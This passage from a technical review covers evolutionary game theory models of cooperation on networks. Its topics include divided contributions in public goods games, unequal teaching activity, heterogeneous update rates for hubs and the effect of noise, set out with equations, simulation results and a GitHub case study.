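The 2008 simulations used 1,000 players with four contacts on average. Half cooperated at the start, and players copied one another by proportional imitation. The results use a normalised factor, η = F/(z + 1), where z is the average number of contacts. At η = 1, a player who contributes to a group of average size gets back exactly the amount they put in from their own contribution.

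Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*, report that with a cost per player, cooperators survived on scale-free networks from η = 0.3, or F = 1.5 with four contacts on average. The threshold on lattices is more than twice as high, and cooperators took over scale-free networks at values of η where regular networks had no cooperators. With a cost per game, uneven networks helped cooperators much less. Pacheco also tracked players by their number of contacts and found that the best-connected ones turned to cooperation first.

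Links between hubs help cooperating hubs hold their positions in two-player games. In group games, however, Perc and colleagues report that cooperation suffers when players with similar numbers of contacts link to one another, and that it starts at a lower F when hubs link to poorly connected players. Pacheco's condition may explain this, since a hub whose contacts are also hubs plays in large groups, which return little of what each member puts in.

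### The same idea with two players

*Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* (Pacheco, Pinheiro and Santos, 2009) applied the two rules to games between pairs. Each cooperator contributes to a pot, which grows by the factor F, and the two players split it equally. If every cooperator contributes the same amount c, mutual cooperation earns each player (F − 1)c, a lone cooperator earns Fc/2 − c, its partner earns Fc/2, and mutual defection earns nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma when F is between 1 and 2. A cooperator gives up c(1 − F/2) and its partner gains Fc/2, so the benefit-to-cost ratio is F/(2 − F). The ratio is 3 at F = 1.5 and 9 at F = 1.8.

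If the two players pay different costs, c₁ and c₂, player i earns

$$P_i=\frac{F(c_1s_1+c_2s_2)}{2}-c_is_i$$

where s is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector. Players who divide a fixed total among their contacts pay c/k per game, so the partners' benefits shrink along with the costs. The table shows a game between a hub with 20 contacts and a player with two, at F = 1.8 and c = 1.

| Hub | Partner | Hub's payoff | Partner's payoff |
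|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 0.445 | −0.005 |
| Cooperates | Defects | −0.005 | 0.045 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 0.450 | −0.050 |
| Defects | Defects | 0 | 0 |

Both players still earn more by defecting, whatever the other does, but the hub gives up only 0.005 by cooperating, while its partner gives up 0.05. The partner also earns slightly less under mutual cooperation than under mutual defection, so for the partner the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. This happens to the player with fewer contacts whenever the other has more than F/(2 − F) times as many.

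A hub with 20 contacts, half of them cooperating, earns a total of 9 if it defects and 7 if it cooperates at a cost of 1 per game. If every cooperator instead divides a total cost of 1 equally among its games, and the hub's contacts have two contacts each, the hub earns 4.5 by defecting and 4.4 by cooperating.

Pacheco and colleagues simulated 1,000 players who used the Fermi rule with K = 0.1. On regular networks, defectors dominated for every F between 1 and 2, whether or not cooperators divided their contribution. Dividing it changes little there because it scales down all payoffs equally, which acts like an increase in noise. On networks grown by preferential attachment, dividing the contribution raised cooperation across the whole range of F. The gain was moderate on networks grown by uniform attachment, which lack large hubs.

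The difference was greatest on dense networks. At F = 1.8 on scale-free networks, cooperators who made a full contribution to each game could hardly survive once players had more than 10 contacts on average. When they divided one contribution among their games, they survived with about four times as many contacts.

Pacheco and colleagues also calculated the gradient of selection. When cooperators on scale-free networks divided the cost, the share they needed to spread fell almost to zero. It was below 0.4 per cent at F = 1.5 and below 0.6 per cent at F = 1.25, or two to three players out of 500. These figures assume that every cooperator already has a cooperating neighbour. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation under the Distributed Prisoner's Dilemma*, Pinheiro, Santos and Pacheco placed the cooperators at random and found a negative gradient at every share of cooperators, so cooperators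 still need cooperating neighbours before they can spread.

### Diversity or cheaper cooperation?

Dividing a fixed contribution makes contributions more diverse, but it also means that hubs give up a much smaller share of their income to cooperate. The 2008 study attributes the gain in cooperation to diversity, as do Perc and colleagues in their review. Other results in the review point to the smaller share that hubs give up. In one group of simulations, cooperation suffered badly when players with more contacts contributed more, and it improved when they contributed less. Contributions were unequal in both cases, so inequality alone cannot explain the improvement. Giving hubs a larger share of each pot also helped.

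Flores, Vainstein and colleagues (2023) tested unequal contributions without hubs in *Heterogeneous contributions can jeopardize cooperation in the Public Goods Game*. They placed cooperators who gave 0.5, 1 or 2 on a square lattice, where each player's payoff came only from the group around it. When everyone gave the same amount, a larger contribution had the same effect as less noise. The threshold F for cooperators to survive was lowest, about 4.3, when each gave 0.4. It was 4.58 when each gave 1 and 4.8 when each gave 2.

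The threshold of a mixed population was the lowest threshold among its contributions, so diversity gave no advantage over the best uniform contribution. At somewhat higher F, diversity did harm, because cooperators who gave 2 displaced those who gave less. At F = 4.77, cooperators who gave 2 died out when they were the only cooperators but survived alongside cooperators who gave 0.5. Cooperation in this mixture was higher than when all cooperators gave 2 but lower than when all gave 0.5, so whether diversity seems to help depends on which uniform population the mixture is compared with.

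In the model of Flores and colleagues, players copied the size of a contribution along with the strategy. When players on a network instead divide a fixed contribution among their contacts, a player who copies a cooperating hub starts to cooperate, but the amount it puts into each game depends on its own number of contacts. In the first example, a contact who copies the hub puts 0.33 into each game, nearly seven times as much as the hub does. The hubs' small contributions therefore cannot spread through copying.

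Dividing contributions does not help on regular networks, which is also evidence that diversity matters, and not only the lower cost. Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for weak selection. In their approximation, cooperation has a lower threshold for the benefit-to-cost ratio only if contacts are unequal and contributions are divided. With a divided cost, the ratio has to exceed the harmonic mean of the numbers of contacts instead of the average, and the harmonic mean is lower than the average when contacts are unequal. For a large network grown by preferential attachment with four contacts on average, the harmonic mean is about 2.7. On a regular network of degree four, the threshold is 4 whether or not contributions are divided.

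*Heterogeneous investments promote cooperation in evolutionary public goods games* provides weaker evidence that diversity promotes cooperation. Its players invest more in groups with more cooperators, and cooperation rises as investments become more unequal. But this rule directs contributions away from defectors, which would help cooperators even if diversity had no effect.

McAvoy, Allen and Nowak, in *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies*, treated the cost and benefit of cooperating separately, so that either could be a fixed total or grow with the number of contacts. They proved that under weak selection, whether any benefit-to-cost ratio is high enough for cooperation to evolve depends only on how the benefit is distributed. The cost determines how high the ratio must be. Reducing the cost for hubs therefore lowers the required ratio where one exists, but cannot make cooperation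 possible on a network where no ratio is high enough. Dividing the benefit can make it possible. On many random networks, cooperation could evolve if cooperators divided a fixed benefit among their contacts but not if they gave the full benefit to each.

Some of the gain in group games may come from how modellers form the groups. If each player's contacts define a group, hubs belong to many overlapping groups, some of them very large. *Disentangling Social and Group heterogeneities* (Gómez-Gardeñes, 2011) separated group structure from the contact network by placing groups of definite sizes on networks where the number of contacts was more or less unequal. Perc and colleagues report that group structure then determined cooperation, and that the advantage of a scale-free network shrank.

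Cooperation increases when the players with the most contacts, who already have the highest incomes, give up little in each game. The evidence as a whole supports this claim better than the broader one that diversity promotes cooperation.

### Who pays

It is also debatable whether a hub that gives c/20 to each game counts as a cooperator. Pacheco and colleagues defend counting it as one with the example of a celebrity at a charity event, whose admirers copy the act of giving and not the amount. Halliday (2008), in *Diversity and Cooperation*, objects that people may expect a fair share and regard a rich person's small gift as defection. If people judged hubs this way, hubs would no longer spread cooperation to their contacts.

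The gains in these models can also be very unequal. Halliday quotes the 2008 study's comparison of populations in which everyone cooperates. All players earned the same on regular networks, while payoffs followed a power law on scale-free networks. Dividing a fixed contribution among contacts on scale-free networks produced fewer poor players and more rich ones than making a full contribution to each game.

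McAvoy and colleagues show that some players can lose from universal cooperation. When each cooperator's total cost and total benefit are fixed, their model matches the two-player game with divided costs, but they also allow the benefit to be smaller than the cost. Take a star whose hub has 100 contacts, with a total cost of 1 and a total benefit of 0.8 per cooperator. Each contact gives its whole 0.8 to the hub, and the hub gives 0.008 to each contact. If everyone cooperates, the hub earns 79, each contact loses about 0.99, and the population loses about 20 in total. A cooperating hub still earns more than its defecting contacts once two other contacts cooperate. On a large enough star, under weak selection and pairwise imitation, a single cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a single defector is to take over a population of cooperators.

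On a real network of 379 scientists linked by joint papers, cooperation with a fixed cost and benefit evolved once the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeded 2.57, compared with 7.21 when the cost and benefit grew with the number of contacts. At the lower threshold, universal cooperation left 75 scientists worse off than universal defection. The ratio had to reach 34 before universal cooperation benefited everyone.

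McAvoy and colleagues tested two remedies, and both made cooperation harder to establish. In the first, hubs gave enough that all their contacts came out ahead. In the second, every cooperator put part of its benefit into a pool that the whole population shares. On a star of 100 players with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, everyone gained if about half of each benefit went into the pool, but this doubled the benefit-to-cost ratio needed for selection to favour cooperation.

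## Differences in the ability to pass on a strategy

Hubs are influential because they have many contacts, and high-ranked players because of their payoffs. Attila Szolnoki and György Szabó removed both advantages in a model where everyone has the same number of contacts and plays the same game, but neighbours copy some players more readily than others.

### Teaching activity

Szolnoki and Szabó (2007), in *Cooperation enhanced by inhomogeneous activity of teaching for evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma games*, multiplied the Fermi probability by a factor that belongs to the neighbour. When player x compares itself with neighbour y, it copies y with probability

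$$W = w_y\,\frac{1}{1+\exp[(P_x-P_y)/K]}$$

The factor w_y is y's teaching activity. A share ν of the players, chosen at random at the start, has a reduced activity w between 0 and 1, and the rest have an activity of 1. Players keep their activity whichever strategy they adopt.

Suppose that w = 0.1 and that a player has two neighbours, a full teacher and a weak teacher, both with the same payoff as the player. If the player looks at the full teacher, it copies with a probability of 0.5, and if it looks at the weak teacher, with a probability of 0.05. Strategies therefore pass ten times as readily from a full teacher to a weak teacher with the same payoff as they do in the other direction.

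A weak teacher can overcome this handicap by earning more. The flows in the two directions are equal when its payoff exceeds the full teacher's by

$$K\ln\frac{1}{w}$$

With w = 0.1, the full teacher's advantage is equivalent to a payoff difference of 2.3K, which is 0.23 at K = 0.1 and 2.3 at K = 1. This advantage approaches zero as the noise K does.

Teaching activity also makes it possible to isolate the effect of variation. Giving every player the same w slows all copying equally and leaves the final share of cooperators unchanged, so any gain in cooperation in a mixed population must come from the differences in w.

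### Results on two lattices

Szolnoki and Szabó simulated the game on the square lattice and the kagome lattice, which behave very differently at low noise when players are identical. On the kagome lattice with b = 1.03 and K = 0.5, the share of cooperators rose as weak teachers became more common, peaked when weak teachers made up about half the population, and then fell to its original level. The peak was higher for lower w. When w was low enough, defectors died out around the peak, although exploiting a cooperator still gave a higher payoff than cooperating with one.

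With w = 0.1 and half the players weak, the critical temptation rose on both lattices. The increase depended on the noise K and vanished as K approached zero, as the formula for the head start suggests. In that limit, cooperators on the square lattice died out at any temptation above 1, as they do among identical players.

The difference was largest at very high noise, where the critical temptation levelled off above 1 instead of falling to 1 as it does among identical players. A calculation that treats the population as well mixed does not reproduce this effect, but an approximation that tracks all 64 combinations of strategy and teaching activity on a three-player triangle reproduced it for the kagome lattice.

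Three control experiments showed that some forms of inequality in copying do not help cooperators. The table gives the results on the square lattice with w = 0.1 and K = 1.

| What Szolnoki and Szabó slowed down | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|
| Copying from half the players, placed at random | Large increase |
| Copying by half the players, placed at random | Almost none |
| Copying in both directions along half the links | Almost none |
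| Copying from half the players, placed in a checkerboard pattern | Increase at low b, decrease at high b |

The second result was unexpected because a slow learner also copies an ordinary neighbour ten times less often than that neighbour copies it, so the imbalance is as large as with unequal teaching.

Unequal teaching affects whom players follow, while unequal learning affects only how quickly they do so. Suppose payoffs are roughly equal and a player has two cooperating and two defecting neighbours. If the cooperators are full teachers and the defectors are weak ones, the player switches to cooperation ten times as readily as it switches back, so it cooperates about 91 per cent of the time. If the player is instead a slow learner among ordinary neighbours, it switches a tenth as often in either direction and still cooperates half the time.

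This control is evidence against the idea that persistent players on a lattice become leaders simply because their neighbours copy them more often than they copy their neighbours. Persistence may still help when it depends on payoffs or when persistent players also tend to have many contacts.

### Why full teachers need each other

Szolnoki and Szabó reported no simple explanation for the gain. A year later, Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2008) traced it to the feedback around hubs in *Diversity of reproduction rate supports cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma game*.

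On the square lattice, a cooperating full teacher may be next to a defecting one, with weak teachers as the other three neighbours of each. Once the weak teachers have copied the full teacher beside them, the cooperator earns 3. The defector earns only b, from its one cooperating neighbour, so it will probably copy the cooperator.

The feedback requires a full teacher to have both weak and full teachers as neighbours. Without weak teachers around it, it has no reliable followers, and without another full teacher nearby, it has nobody influential to convert it. If weak teachers make up 90 per cent of the population, 66 per cent of the full teachers have no other full teacher next to them, and if weak teachers make up 10 per cent, the same share have no weak teacher next to them. At an even split, each figure is only 6 per cent, which fits the position of the peak.

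The checkerboard result fits too, because full teachers in that arrangement have only weak teachers as neighbours. A full teacher that defects can therefore return to cooperation only by copying a weak teacher, which it does at a tenth of the normal rate.

### Small-world and scale-free networks

Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó extended the model to networks with long-range links and networks with hubs. They divided payoffs by the number of contacts, so that any gain would come from teaching activity and not from the higher total payoffs of well-connected players.

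The small-world networks were square lattices with some links rewired, keeping four links per player. At b = 1.14 and K = 0.08, no cooperators survived on the original lattice without weak teachers. With 60 per cent weak teachers and more than half the links rewired, about 45 per cent of players cooperated. Some of that increase came from the rewiring, since the benefit of weak teachers grew with the share of rewired links, up to about half. Cooperation was highest with about 60 per cent weak teachers, however many links were rewired.

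When every player has four contacts, dividing payoffs by degree has the same effect as multiplying the noise by four, so K = 0.08 corresponds to K = 0.32 with accumulated payoffs. At this noise level, cooperation in the baseline of identical players on the square lattice survives up to its highest temptation, but b = 1.14 is still well above that limit.

On Barabási–Albert networks with K = 0.1, cooperators died out above b = 1.09 when all players were equally influential. When half the players, chosen at random, were weak teachers (less able to pass on their strategies), cooperators survived up to b = 1.26. At b = 1.04, the same mixture raised cooperation from a low level to 100%.

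The gain was much larger when teaching activity followed the number of contacts. Szolnoki and colleagues set

$$w_y=\frac{z_y}{z_{max}}$$

where z_y is the player's degree and z_max is the degree of the largest hub. Cooperators then survived at every temptation between 1 and 2, although payoffs were still averages. Accumulated payoffs without any difference in teaching activity gave even more cooperation.

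The paper describes this rule as letting strategies cross every link with the same probability in both directions, but its simulation procedure has a different effect. Suppose a player with two contacts is linked to the largest hub, which has 200, and their payoffs are equal. The player looks at the hub in half of its revisions and copies it in 25 per cent of all its revisions. The hub looks at the player once in 200 revisions, and then copies it with a probability of only 0.5 × 2/200, or 0.5 per cent. The player therefore copies the hub 10,000 times as often per revision as the hub copies the player. Without the factor of 2/200, the ratio would be 100.

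In *Diversity-optimized cooperation on complex networks* (2009), Yang and colleagues varied how strongly players favour well-connected neighbours when choosing whom to learn from. Cooperation was highest when this preference was of intermediate strength, and it spread less well when hubs had too much influence.

### Influence that grows with use

In *Coevolution of teaching activity promotes cooperation*, Szolnoki and Perc (2008) let differences in teaching activity develop during play, whereas assigning them by hand leaves their origin unexplained. All players on a square lattice start with an activity of 0.01. Whenever a player passes on its strategy, its activity rises by a fixed increment Δw. All activities stop changing once any player's activity reaches 1.

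With an increment of 0.07, one successful transfer raises a player's activity from 0.01 to 0.08, which makes the next success more likely. It takes 15 transfers to reach 1. In the simulations this typically happened within about 100 rounds, long before the share of cooperators settled.

An increment of about 0.07 produced the most cooperation. Players hardly differed with much smaller increments, while with much larger ones the first successes ended the process and left nearly everyone at 0.01. At the best increment, the final activities followed an exponential distribution, in which many players had little influence and a few had a lot.

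Szolnoki and Perc compared this population with one in which half the players had a fixed activity of 0.1 and the other half 1. At K = 2, cooperators withstood higher temptations when activities evolved, and this advantage grew with noise. A version in which activities kept growing and were rescaled by the current maximum gave the same results, so the first rounds determined which players became influential.

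Szolnoki and Perc (2008), in *Promoting cooperation in social dilemmas via simple coevolutionary rules*, tested whether cooperation benefits most when only cooperators gain influence. They compared two rules that raised a player's activity by 0.1, one only when the player passed on cooperation and the other only when the player passed on defection.

Cooperators benefited both when only cooperators could gain influence and when only defectors could, but the second rule helped cooperators more in the long run. At T = 1.2, S = 0 and K = 2, cooperators did well at first under the first rule, then died out. Under the second, cooperation dropped steeply at first, then recovered and persisted.

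Defectors do better than cooperators in the random starting arrangement, so a rule that rewards defectors creates more influential players. Those players all begin as defectors. They convert their neighbours, lose their income and eventually copy a cooperator. They keep their teaching activity when they switch, so the influence they gained by spreading defection now spreads cooperation. In Szolnoki and Perc's simulations, the share of cooperators among influential players started at zero and later rose above the share in the whole population.

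The rewards need to come fairly quickly. Cooperation rose with the probability that a successful transfer earned an increment, but a probability of 40 per cent was enough for most of the benefit.

The first of the two papers concludes that large social differences are vital for cooperation, and that it seems just to ask the less fortunate to accept them, provided that the leaders cooperate. The model gives little support for this. Its social differences are only differences in the ability to make others copy one's strategy. Every player on the lattice has four neighbours and plays for the same stakes, so in a fully cooperative population the least influential player earns as much as the most influential one.

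### Players who revise at different speeds

Players can also differ in how often they reconsider their strategy. Judging by Szolnoki and Szabó's second control, this should make almost no difference on a lattice. However, in *Diversity of reproduction time scale promotes cooperation in spatial prisoner's dilemma games*, Wu, Rong and Holme (2009) found that it clearly benefits cooperation in a model where players' past payoffs carry over.

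In their model, a player's fitness f, which replaces the payoff in the Fermi rule, is a running average:

$$f(t) = a\,f(t-1)+(1-a)\,g$$

Here *g* is the payoff from the current round and *a* sets how much the past counts. In each round a player is replaced with probability *p* by a copy of a neighbour or of itself, and the newcomer starts with a fitness of 1. Wu, Rong and Holme simulated 10,000 players on a square lattice with very low noise.

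When all players had the same p, cooperation was highest at an intermediate value, about 0.41 for a = 0.1 and 0.12 for a = 0.9. At a = 0.9, an even mixture of players with p = 0.1 and players with p = 0.9 cooperated more than a uniform population with the same average rate (p = 0.5) or the same average lifespan (p = 0.18). These comparisons rule out the possibility that the mixture does better merely because its average speed is more favorable.

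Speed matters here but not in the earlier control because fitness is a running average. A cooperator surrounded by cooperators earns 4 per round. With a = 0.9, its fitness is 1.3 after one round and 2.95 after ten. Slow players live for ten rounds on average and fast ones for little more than one, so a slow cooperator in a cluster builds up a higher fitness than a fast one. This difference makes the fast players followers of the slow ones.

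Two more recent studies report that unequal speeds increase cooperation in other settings. *An Evolutionary Game With the Game Transitions Based on the Markov Process* (2025) reports more cooperators when the intervals between revisions followed an exponential or power-law distribution than when they were fixed. However, fixed intervals made all players revise at the same moment, so part of the gain may come from players no longer revising simultaneously.

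*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) studies players who meet repeatedly and adjust their own behaviour instead of copying neighbours. Its simulations drew learning rates between 0.01 and 0.39 from symmetric distributions, so the average stayed at 0.2. Cooperation was more likely when learning rates varied more and when populations were larger. Differences in learning speed can therefore matter when players respond to one another's past behaviour, even though they hardly affect copying on a lattice.

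### Hubs that seldom revise

Under weak selection with averaged payoffs, hubs usually make it harder for a single cooperator to take over. *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* (Meng, Cornelius and colleagues, 2024) showed that hubs can make it easier if they revise their strategies less often than other players.

Each player i has its own update rate λ_i. The next player to revise is i with probability λ_i/Λ, where Λ is the sum of all the rates. That player copies one of its neighbours, with a probability proportional to the neighbour's fitness, as in death–birth updating. Cooperators pay c to give each neighbour b. Meng and colleagues proved that weak selection favours cooperation when b/c exceeds

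$$C^*=\frac{\sum_{i,j}k_i\,p^{(2)}_{ij}\,\eta_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}k_i\,p^{(3)}_{ij}\,\eta_{ij}-\sum_{i,j}k_i\,p^{(1)}_{ij}\,\eta_{ij}}$$

provided that the denominator is positive. Here k_i is the number of contacts of player i, and p with the superscript n is the probability that a random walk of n steps from i ends at j. The quantity η_ij is the average time until two lines of descent, traced back from i and j, meet in a common ancestor. It solves

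$$\eta_{ij}=\frac{\Lambda}{N(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)}+\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j}\sum_k p^{(1)}_{ik}\,\eta_{kj}+\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j}\sum_k p^{(1)}_{jk}\,\eta_{ik}$$

with η_ii = 0. Looking back in time, one of the two players was the last to revise. It was i with probability λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j), and in that case i's strategy came from a random neighbour k. The first term is the average time since that revision, which is long if both players seldom revise. With equal rates, the condition becomes the one that Allen and colleagues found.

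Two stars joined at their hubs show how much the rates can matter. With 20 leaves on each star, players have just under two contacts on average. Solving the equations for this network gives the following ratios.

| Update rate | Revisions by a hub for each revision by a leaf | Critical benefit-to-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to number of contacts | 21 | 13.1 |
| Equal | 1 | 2.6 |
| Inversely proportional to number of contacts | 0.05 | 1.15 |

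As the stars grow, the last figure approaches 1, so almost any benefit above the cost is enough. Varying the rates cannot help on a single star, because the denominator is zero whatever the rates are.

Meng and colleagues describe how cooperation takes over two joined stars. A cooperator first occupies one hub, and the leaves around it start to cooperate. That hub then converts the other hub, whose leaves follow. The process fails if the first hub copies a single defecting leaf before its cluster has formed. A hub that revises its strategy as often as its leaves do has many chances to copy a defector, but one that revises a twentieth as often keeps its strategy long enough for the leaves to follow.

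Counting cooperating neighbours also shows the effect. If a cooperator has on average Q more cooperating neighbours than a defector does, its advantage in average payoff is bQ/k̄ − c, where k̄ is the average number of contacts. When everyone revises their strategy at the same rate, Q is about 1, which gives the familiar threshold b/c > k̄. Meng and colleagues found that Q rises above 1 when hubs revise rarely and falls below 1 when they revise often.

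### The general rule for update rates

For large networks, Meng and colleagues reduced the condition to a rule about pairs of linked players. The threshold falls below the average number of contacts if

$$(k_i-k_j)(\lambda_i-\lambda_j)<0$$

for every linked pair, which means that the player with more contacts revises less often. It rises above the average if the better-connected player revises more often. If all players have the same number of contacts, the product is zero, and the threshold stays close to the average whatever the rates.

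This result is only an approximation. It agrees with Szolnoki and Szabó's results for unequal learners on the two lattices, although those players followed the Fermi rule. Meng and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that searches for the best rates on a given network. Even on a lattice, the rates it found were unequal, but the improvement was much smaller than on scale-free networks.

The theory was checked with ten million simulation runs at each setting, on networks of about 100 players with six contacts on average. With equal rates, cooperation needed the highest benefit-to-cost ratio on the scale-free network and the lowest on the lattice, out of four network types. With rates inversely proportional to degree, the order reversed, and the ratio on the scale-free network fell below six. Making the rates fall faster with degree, up to the inverse fourth power, strengthened the effect. The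 approximation also matched simulations on two networks of recorded face-to-face contacts, one from an office building and one from a high school.

The same threshold applies to other two-player games. Cooperation is favoured if

$$R > P+(T-S)\,\frac{C^*-1}{C^*+1}$$

In the "temptation only" form of the prisoner's dilemma, a critical ratio of 6 corresponds to a temptation of 1.4.

Hubs gain the same kind of influence from revising their strategies slowly as from teaching strongly. In Meng and colleagues' theory, if payoffs have no effect, a player's chance of eventually spreading its strategy to everyone is proportional to k_i/λ_i, where k_i is its number of contacts and λ_i is the rate at which it revises its strategy. With λ_i = 1/k_i, the chance is proportional to k_i². It is also proportional to k_i² under the rule of Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó, in which teaching activity is proportional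 to k_i.

Meng and colleagues use their result to reinterpret the simulations in which Santos and Pacheco found that hubs promote cooperation. Those simulations used proportional imitation, under which hubs rarely switch strategy, so they already contained slow hubs. When Meng and colleagues ran the same kind of simulation with death–birth updating and equal update rates, scale-free networks had less cooperation than more even networks. The copying rule therefore explains part of the disagreement between the simulations and the theory, along with how payoffs are counted and the strength of selection.

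The disadvantage of hubs at equal rates may also be smaller than it seems. Meng and colleagues' formula for large networks puts the threshold near the average number of contacts, even when contacts are very unequal. Allen and colleagues estimate it as the average number of contacts that a player's neighbours have, which is higher on such networks. In small networks like the simulated ones, uneven degrees raise the threshold under either estimate. On networks whose links change over time, the advantage of uneven degrees depends on speed. *Temporality modulates the effect of network heterogeneity on cooperation fixation* finds that a single cooperator takes over sooner on very uneven networks.

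### Firm hubs in theory and on GitHub

In Wang's 2026 model of persistence, players differ in the weight they give their own strategy when they revise it. When players with few contacts were already persistent, making hubs slightly more persistent raised the benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperators needed, but making hubs very persistent lowered it, in some cases below the level for hubs that ignored their own strategy altogether.

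The outcome is much simpler when persistence depends on strategy. Cooperators are then favoured exactly when they are more persistent than defectors. Payoffs hardly matter, because a difference in persistence has its full effect even when selection is weak. Like Zhou and colleagues' theorem when targets depend on strategy, this result assumes that cooperators have an advantage without explaining why.

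Wang also looked for the predicted pattern on GitHub, a website where programmers work on one another's projects. The network linked 464,853 developers through a week of collaboration, and the hubs were the best-connected 5 per cent. Wang counted work on someone else's project as cooperation, and classed a hub as firm if it behaved consistently across projects and often rejected changes proposed by outsiders. Wang then measured how much the hubs' collaborators cooperated on 12 February 2025.

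| Hub | Average cooperation among its collaborators |
|---|---|
| Not firm, did not look at collaborators' work that day | 0.327 |
| Firm, did not look | 0.375 |
| Not firm, looked | 0.444 |
| Firm, looked | 0.544 |

Cooperation first fell and then rose as hubs became firmer, as the model predicts for persistent hubs. Firmness still predicted cooperation after controlling for differences in activity and number of contacts. The effect of looking at collaborators' work was too uncertain to distinguish from chance, so the data support only one of the model's two predictions about hubs.

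The data do not show that firm hubs cause cooperation around them. Developers who contribute a lot to other people's projects may prefer to work with selective maintainers, which would produce the same pattern. Wang also did not measure payoffs or whether any developer copied another, and the theory depends on both.

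## What the mechanisms share and where their predictions differ

In most of these models, players change strategy by copying a neighbour. A lasting difference between players can affect copying at several points, and one formula shows where. When player x revises, it adopts neighbour y's strategy with probability

$$W_{x\leftarrow y} = \Pi_{xy}\; w_y\; \frac{1}{1+\exp[(P_x-P_y)/K]}$$

Here Π_xy is the chance that x picks y for comparison, w_y is y's teaching activity, and the fraction is the Fermi rule's payoff comparison.

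| Difference between players | Where it enters |
|---|---|
| Rank | The payoffs, through the multipliers |
| Aspiration as a preference for high earners | The chance of picking y |
| Aspiration as a target payoff | Outside the formula, since it decides whether x revises at all |
| Number of contacts | The payoffs, if they accumulate, and the chance of picking y |
| Divided contributions | The payoffs, through a lower cost per game |
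| Teaching activity | w |
| Carefulness | K, which then belongs to x |
| Persistence or update rate | An extra factor that belongs to x |

*Bipartite Graphs as Models of Population Structures in Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* attributes the influence of hubs to two effects of their high degree. Hubs collect payoffs from many games, and their neighbours often pick them as models to imitate.

This second advantage depends on which player starts the comparison. In some models the source of a strategy picks a neighbour to convert, so a hub with 200 contacts reaches a given neighbour in one attempt out of 200, while a neighbour with two contacts reaches the hub in one out of two. Who starts makes no difference on a lattice, but it reverses the hub's advantage on a scale-free network. Szolnoki and colleagues describe their procedure both ways. They state that strategies cross each link equally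 often in both directions when teaching activity is proportional to degree, which is correct only if the source picks the neighbour.

### What noise erases

Take two linked players, A and B, who are equally likely to pick each other, and write d for (P_A − P_B)/K. The payoff comparison makes B copy A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)) and A copy B with probability 1/(1 + e^d). Dividing one by the other leaves e^d, so

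$$\frac{W_{B\leftarrow A}}{W_{A\leftarrow B}} = \frac{w_A}{w_B}\,\exp\!\left[\frac{P_A-P_B}{K}\right]$$

More noise shrinks the payoff term towards 1 but does not change the ratio of teaching activities. It also does not change the effect of a preference for high earners. If both players have the same preference u, and the sums over their neighbours in the choice formula are equal, the preference multiplies the ratio of copying rates by exp[u(P_A − P_B)], which does not contain K. The table shows this ratio, the rate at which B copies A divided by the rate at which A copies B.

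| Noise K | A earns 1 more | A has ten times the teaching activity, equal payoffs | A earns 1 more, and both prefer high earners (u = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 10 | 60,000 |
| 0.4 | 12 | 10 | 33 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 10 | 3.0 |
| Very high | 1 | 10 | 2.7 |

This reasoning is an inference about one pair of players at one moment. Szolnoki and Szabó's simulations support it for teaching activity, which helped cooperators most at very high noise and not at all near zero noise. At very low noise, a teaching advantage matters only between players with nearly equal payoffs. On a square lattice, a neighbouring cooperator and defector earn exactly the same only at special temptation values such as 1.5, where a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours earns as much as a defector with two.

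Perc and Wang found that a preference for high earners produced a gain at every noise level they tried. Perc and Szolnoki ran the rank model only at K = 0.1, so the expected loss of its gain at high noise is an inference. The argument does not apply to the best-known simulations of hubs, because they use proportional imitation, which has no noise parameter.

A large ratio does not guarantee cooperation either, as Szolnoki and Szabó's control experiment with slow learners showed.

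### Cooperators among influential players

If hubs and strong teachers help cooperation for the same reason, cooperators should be more common among them than in the population as a whole. Szolnoki and colleagues measured this excess in four models, all at K = 0.1. The table lists the models from smallest excess to largest.

| Network | Payoffs | Teaching activity | Players counted as influential |
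|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-free | Normalised | Half the players weak, at random | Full teachers |
| Small-world, 90% of links rewired | Normalised | Half the players weak, at random | Full teachers |
| Scale-free | Normalised | Proportional to degree | Best-connected players |
| Scale-free | Accumulated | Equal | Best-connected players |

The excess was positive in every model wherever both strategies survived. It shrank to zero only as the population approached full cooperation or full defection, where no excess is possible. Szolnoki and Szabó had already found the same pattern on their lattices, with fewer cooperators among weak teachers than among full ones.

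The order of the four models is weak evidence of which mechanism is stronger, because the largest possible excess depends on the size of the group. Full teachers make up half the population, so if 30 per cent of all players cooperate, at most 60 per cent of full teachers can, an excess of 30 percentage points. The best-connected group is the top third of the range of degrees on a logarithmic scale, which is fewer than one player in a thousand in a population of 100,000. With the same 30 per cent cooperating overall, everyone in this group could cooperate, an excess of 70 points.

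The measurement is good evidence that teaching activity and degree work in similar ways. In the models with random teaching activity, full teachers copy others as readily as weak teachers do, so their excess cannot come from being harder to convert. Hubs with accumulated payoffs, however, seldom copy anyone, which may explain some of their excess.

Rank was not among the four models. Szolnoki and colleagues include it by analogy, arguing that low-ranked players also follow a high-ranked neighbour. The analogy is reasonable, but it does not extend to Perc and Wang's aspirations, because ambitious players are no more influential than others if the preference belongs to the player who is choosing.

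### How closely should influential players be linked?

Szolnoki and colleagues add that the feedback works only if links between influential players are rare. Yet cooperation on scale-free networks benefits from links between hubs.

Perc, Szolnoki and Szabó (2008), in *Restricted connections among distinguished players support cooperation*, varied these links directly. On a square lattice, a share μ of the players were full teachers, with a teaching activity of 1, and the rest had a teaching activity of 0.01. With probability p, a full teacher tried to pass its strategy to a distant full teacher instead of a neighbour. Everyone still played only with their four nearest neighbours, so the long-range links changed who influenced whom but did not directly affect payoffs. Noise was 2 in most runs.

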